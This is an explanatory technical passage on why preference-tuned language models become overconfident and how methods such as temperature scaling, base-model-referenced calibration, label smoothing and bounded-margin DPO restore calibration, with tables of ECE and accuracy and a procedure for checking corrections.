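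Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a layer's output whether a confident answer was right. After ten passes of DPO, a probe on layer 24 of Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.79, about the same as before DPO, so the model's internal state still carried information about its errors even though its final confidence was high on both right and wrong answers. A probe can detect that an answer is probably wrong without identifying the correct one.

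### What probing can show about cause

The late rise in the margin does not show that tuning caused overconfidence in the late layers. Huang and colleagues selected only answers with high final confidence, so every group had to end with a large margin. The base model's confident answers showed the same late rise, whether right or wrong, and its wrong answers took a lasting lead at layer 27.9, only half a layer earlier than the tuned model's. Tuning instead changed how many wrong answers reached that level of confidence, which the counts show without the logit lens.

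Some evidence also points to changes in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues report much lower entropy at layer 16 in tuned models than in base models, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that overconfidence emerges strictly in late layers. The logit lens might also miss an early decision, because a middle layer can carry information in a form that the final step doesn't decode properly.

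A fairer comparison would trace the same questions through both models, including those on which the base model ended up unsure, but it would only show where the models differ. To test the cause, a researcher could replace the tuned model's late layers with the base model's and count confident errors again, then do the same with the middle layers. If only the late replacement reduced the errors without making the answers worse, the late layers would be the likely source. However, swapped layers may not work well together, so a fall in confidence could simply mean that the swap had broken the model. Changing the training avoids that problem. Huang and colleagues reduced confident errors by limiting the margin during DPO, which is better evidence that margin growth in training contributes to overconfidence, but it doesn't show which layers are responsible.

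## Restoring calibration and checking the cost

The easiest way to correct an overconfident tuned model is to adjust its confidence without changing its answers. Retraining can correct more of the overconfidence, but it can also make the answers worse. With either approach, a lower ECE on one question set doesn't show that the confidences have become more useful.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a fixed number τ before converting them into probabilities. If option i has the logit zᵢ,

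confidence in option i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

This is the same formula used for temperature in sampling, but here it changes only the reported confidence. A temperature τ above 1 makes the model less confident. Researchers choose τ by finding the value that minimises the average of −ln p(right answer) on questions with known answers.

In the 100-question example, the tuned model gave 80 answers at a confidence of 0.95, of which 80% were right, and 20 at 0.70, of which 55% were right. If every question had two options, the best temperature would be 2.16, which would lower 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.60. ECE would fall from 0.15 to about 0.01. Most of the remaining error would be in the smaller group, which would need a temperature of 4.2.

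One temperature can be enough. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model on multiple-choice questions by setting it to 2.5.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the options in the same order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. With two options, the questions also keep their order of confidence. With more than two, that order can change, as in this example with four options and a temperature of 2.5:

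| Probabilities of the four options | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 19.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 80% | 58% |
| 82%, 6%, 6%, 6% | 82% | 49% |

The second answer starts with higher confidence than the first but ends with much lower confidence, because a high temperature raises the probabilities of all three alternatives to it. Temperature scaling can therefore make selective prediction slightly better or worse, even though it never changes which answer the model picks.

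### When one temperature doesn't transfer

A tuned model may be 95% confident on easy and hard questions alike. If each question has two options, matching the model's confidence to its accuracy requires a temperature of 2.1 on a set where it is right 80% of the time and 7.3 on a set where it is right 60% of the time, so no single temperature works for both.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured the problem on four tuned models, using a test that combined MMLU with three other multiple-choice sets. The table compares the models' ECE with temperatures fitted to general instruction data and with temperatures fitted to matching questions. The last two columns show results for CALM, their method, trained on the general data.

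| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, general data | Temperature, matching questions | CALM | Accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

The temperature fitted on general data made calibration worse for two of the four models. Plain temperature scaling gave the best result in the table when the temperature was fitted on matching questions.

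CALM is a bilevel method, meaning it solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem fine-tunes the model on example answers, using a loss with an adjustable scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary. The outer problem sets those adjustments to make the model's predictions on other questions as spread out as possible. The outer step needs no correct answers, but it cannot detect whether the model was overconfident before the adjustment, and it would make an underconfident model even less confident.

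Restoring calibration can reduce accuracy. With Mistral, ECE fell by three quarters, but the model gave 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions. If it answered every question, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each mistake, its score would fall from about 20 to 3. Jin and colleagues accepted any setting that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, which is a loose limit for a method meant to make a model more reliable.

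An adaptive temperature leaves the model's weights alone. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, added one small layer that reads the model's internal state and predicts a separate temperature for each token. They trained it on ordinary instruction data. Where the model's top token matched the example answer, the loss rewarded a high probability, and where it didn't, the loss rewarded an even spread over all tokens. These are the ECEs for Llama 2 7B Chat:

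| Question set | Uncorrected | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The improvement on TruthfulQA is large for a method fitted without any of its questions. But the model answered only 32% of them correctly, and its Brier score after the correction was 0.264. Reporting 32% confidence in every answer would have given a better score, 0.218, although choosing that figure requires marking the answers first.

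### Using the base model as a reference

Marked answers are expensive in specialised fields such as medicine. If the base model is well calibrated, a researcher can instead run the base and tuned models on unmarked questions and choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

This fails when the two versions choose different answers. For example, the tuned model may give option B 95%, while the base model gives A 60% and B 40%. With two options, no temperature can bring the tuned model's confidence in B below 50%, so this question pushes the temperature towards infinity. The tuned model may also have learned something that justifies its answer, in which case 40% is the wrong target. DACA, an early version of the method, leaves such questions out.

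Leaving out the questions on which the base and tuned models disagree wastes a lot of data. In *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the median disagreement rate was 29% on medical exam questions and 47% on mathematics problems. Adding about half of those questions back improved calibration, but adding nearly all of them reduced the benefit. SupportCal therefore weights each one by the product of two numbers. The first is the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer divided by its probability for its own top answer (0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, in the example). The second is the average of the same ratio across other base models of similar size. A question therefore has real influence only if the tuned model's answer is plausible under all these models. Compared with DACA, SupportCal reduced average ECE from 0.067 to 0.051 on the medical questions and from 0.078 to 0.057 on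 the mathematics problems.

DiCal, or Dual-Align, also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compare the base and tuned models layer by layer in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. When both models chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions were similar, and the main difference was that the tuned model was more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their predictions separated sharply at one intermediate layer. DiCal fits a single temperature to two targets, the base model's final probabilities and how evenly the base model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the split. The second target gets more weight on questions where the split is sharper.

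For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE was 0.108 without correction, 0.078 with DACA, 0.029 with DiCal and 0.015 with a temperature fitted to marked answers. For Qwen2.5 14B, ECE with DiCal (0.024) was almost as low as with a temperature fitted to marked answers (0.023). DiCal still produces one temperature for a whole question set, but refitting it for a new set requires only the questions, not their answers.

All three methods need a fixed list of options. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles free-form answers by letting the tuned model write the answer and using the base model's average token probability for that text as the confidence. On TriviaQA, this cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.031. On Natural Questions, it cut ECE only from 0.453 to 0.246, while a temperature fitted to answers marked right or wrong reached 0.046. A version that needs less computation avoids running the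 base model by using a learned linear map from the tuned model's last internal state to the base model's. This version's average ECE hardly changed on question sets not used to fit it, while that of ordinary temperature scaling rose by 0.089.

These methods can only be as good as their reference model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* recommends label-free correction only if prior knowledge or a small labeled sample supports the choice of reference. The risk is obvious on TruthfulQA, where the Llama 2 70B base model was already poorly calibrated on free-form questions. Matching a tuned model to it would preserve the base model's confidence in popular falsehoods.

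Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence derived from base models was also poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested. Their alternative draws two answers to each unmarked question and records whether they agree. If a model's token probabilities give 100 answers a confidence of about 0.9, and the second answer agrees with the first on 70 of them, the corrected confidence is 0.70. After this fitting, the model needs to answer each new question only once. The method improved calibration on mathematics and ordinary factual questions, but because it learns to predict agreement, it would give high confidence to a myth that the model repeats every time.

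### Changing the training

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for each example token approaches 1. Label smoothing prevents this by replacing the target of 100% for the example token with 1 − β and spreading the remaining β evenly over the whole vocabulary. With β at 0.1, the ideal probability is about 90%, and a higher probability increases the loss.

Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned base models on Tülu 3 data with and without smoothing, and tested them on MMLU:

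| Model | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% → 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% → 53.1% |

Smoothing helped the 1B and 3B Llama models less. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain that a small network with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probabilities as strongly, so there is less overconfidence to remove. Gemma 2 2B does not fit this explanation well, because it has an even larger vocabulary and was the most overconfident model in the table. They attribute the difference to the way Gemma limits its logits.

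Label smoothing looks much safer during the original fine-tuning on varied data than when it is added afterwards on a narrow set. Jin and colleagues used 2,000 multiple-choice questions to apply it to four models that had already gone through preference training. Each model's average accuracy on five general tests fell by about 14 points.

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues introduced calibration-aware fine-tuning, which corrects overconfidence in preference-trained models through a further round of fine-tuning with calibration as part of the objective. They trace the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which training for the preferred answer leads a model to neglect alternatives that may also be right. In Jin and colleagues' tests on matching questions, the method raised Vicuna's accuracy from 45% to 56% and Mistral's from 60% to 67%, but ECE stayed near 0.24 for all four models. Four of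 the five researchers who ran these tests also developed the original method, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the high ECE.

Bounded-margin DPO changes preference training itself. DPO calculates a margin m for each pair of answers, which grows as the model favours the better one more strongly than the starting model did. The loss, −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, keeps falling however large m becomes. Huang and colleagues replaced m with the smaller of m and a ceiling:

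ceiling = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V),

where H is the entropy of the starting model's prediction and V is the size of the vocabulary. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it stops affecting the training. The ceiling is lower when the starting model was unsure. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is 3.8 for an entropy of zero and 2.8 for an entropy of 3.15 nats.

They trained Mistral 7B for ten passes through the preference data and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%:

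| Passes | Standard DPO: confident errors | Accuracy | ECE | Bounded DPO: confident errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 0.391 | 1,559 | 47.6% | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 1,480 | 47.6% | 0.363 |

The largest cut, 35.3%, comes after the eighth pass, by which time standard DPO had made the model much worse. After one pass, the cut was between 2% and 11% across four starting models. Stopping standard DPO after one pass gives nearly as few confident errors as eight bounded passes, and a lower ECE. The ceiling therefore protects well against overtraining, but it doesn't restore calibration, since ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 with the ceiling in place.

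### Presenting the answer as the user's

Changing the prompt takes much less compute than retraining. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six tuned models a question with an answer already filled in, and asked how confident they were that the answer was right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

On MMLU, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2 and on TruthfulQA, where it averaged 8 to 11 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have the opposite effect.

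To use this finding, a developer can let the model answer, copy the question and answer into a new user message, and ask in that message for the model's confidence in the answer. On MMLU, this lowered average ECE by 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. On TruthfulQA, the reductions were 0.06 to 0.08.

It is less clear that the new confidences are better at identifying errors. Three of the four MMLU options are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence in all four will improve ECE. Even in the user's message, the confidences in the four options summed to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method. The effect was also similar for right and wrong answers. For percentages, the wording of the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the difference.

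### Five measures that removed few confident errors

Huang and colleagues also tried to catch confident errors without retraining. They applied five measures to Llama 3 8B's answers to 4,422 questions. The answers included 324 confident errors, and the researchers wanted each measure to keep at least 97% of the correct answers.

| Measure | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
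| Telling the model to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to correct itself | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Taking a vote among ten samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Rejecting answers with high entropy | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The first two fail the 97% condition badly. When Llama 3.1 8B had to correct itself, it kept only 1.9% of its right answers. The other three do little better than withholding 3% of all answers at random, which would keep 97% of the right ones and remove about 3% of the confident errors.

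Temperature scaling would not solve this problem either. It could bring all these errors below 95% confidence, but it would also lower the confidence of many right answers.

### How flattening can lower ECE

Confidences can have an ECE of 0 and still be useless for deciding which answers to check. The tuned model in the 100-question example is right 75% of the time, so if a developer replaced every confidence with 0.75, ECE would be 0 but every answer would look equally reliable. The table compares this extreme correction with the temperature of 2.16. The last three columns give the penalised score per 100 questions.

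| Confidences | ECE | Signed gap | Brier score | AUROC | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.200 | 0.61 | 25 | 16 | −80 |
| Temperature of 2.16 | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0.178 | 0.61 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Always 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The constant has the best ECE but never scores higher than the temperature. It prevents the large loss at k = 9 because the software declines every question, but at k = 3 it gives up the 16 points that even the uncorrected confidences earn.

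A real correction can lower ECE without improving the Brier score. For Llama 2 13B Chat on TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues' adaptive temperature cut ECE from 0.150 to 0.061, but the Brier score stayed at 0.200. The answers were the same, so the confidences most likely became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which cancelled the gain in calibration. Using a single temperature gave almost the same ECE, 0.065, and a better Brier score, 0.185.

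Accuracy at a fixed confidence threshold can rise even when a method ranks answers no better. Tan and colleagues report that, at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the TriviaQA answers that passed were more accurate with BaseCal than with the tuned model's own confidences. But lower confidences let fewer answers pass, and a smaller set of the highest-confidence answers is usually more accurate. Comparing accuracy at equal coverage, with the same share of answers accepted under each method, would show whether the ranking had improved.

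### A checking procedure

1. Fit the correction on part of one ordinary question set, then freeze every setting.
2. Test it on the rest of that set, on at least two other ordinary sets of different difficulty, and on an adversarial set such as TruthfulQA. Report each set separately.
3. For each set, give accuracy, ECE, the signed gap and the penalised score at several values of k, before and after the correction. Add AUROC or accuracy at equal coverage to detect flattening.
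4. Include two simple rivals: a single temperature, and a constant confidence equal to the accuracy on the fitting questions.
5. Use the paired bootstrap to put a margin of error on every change.
6. If the method changes the model's weights, repeat some general tests of ability, and count refusals before and after.

The signed gap is the quickest way to spot a correction that has merely lowered all the confidences. If the gap falls from 20 points to zero on a hard set but also from zero to −20 on an easy set, the model is no better at telling the two kinds of question apart, even though its calibration on the hard set has improved.

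For the same reason, an adversarial set is a poor choice for fitting a correction meant for general use. If a model is 95% confident on two-option questions in such a set but right only 60% of the time, a temperature of 7.3 is needed to lower its confidence to 60%. On ordinary two-option questions where the model is also 95% confident but right 80% of the time, that temperature would turn 15 points of overconfidence into 20 points of underconfidence.
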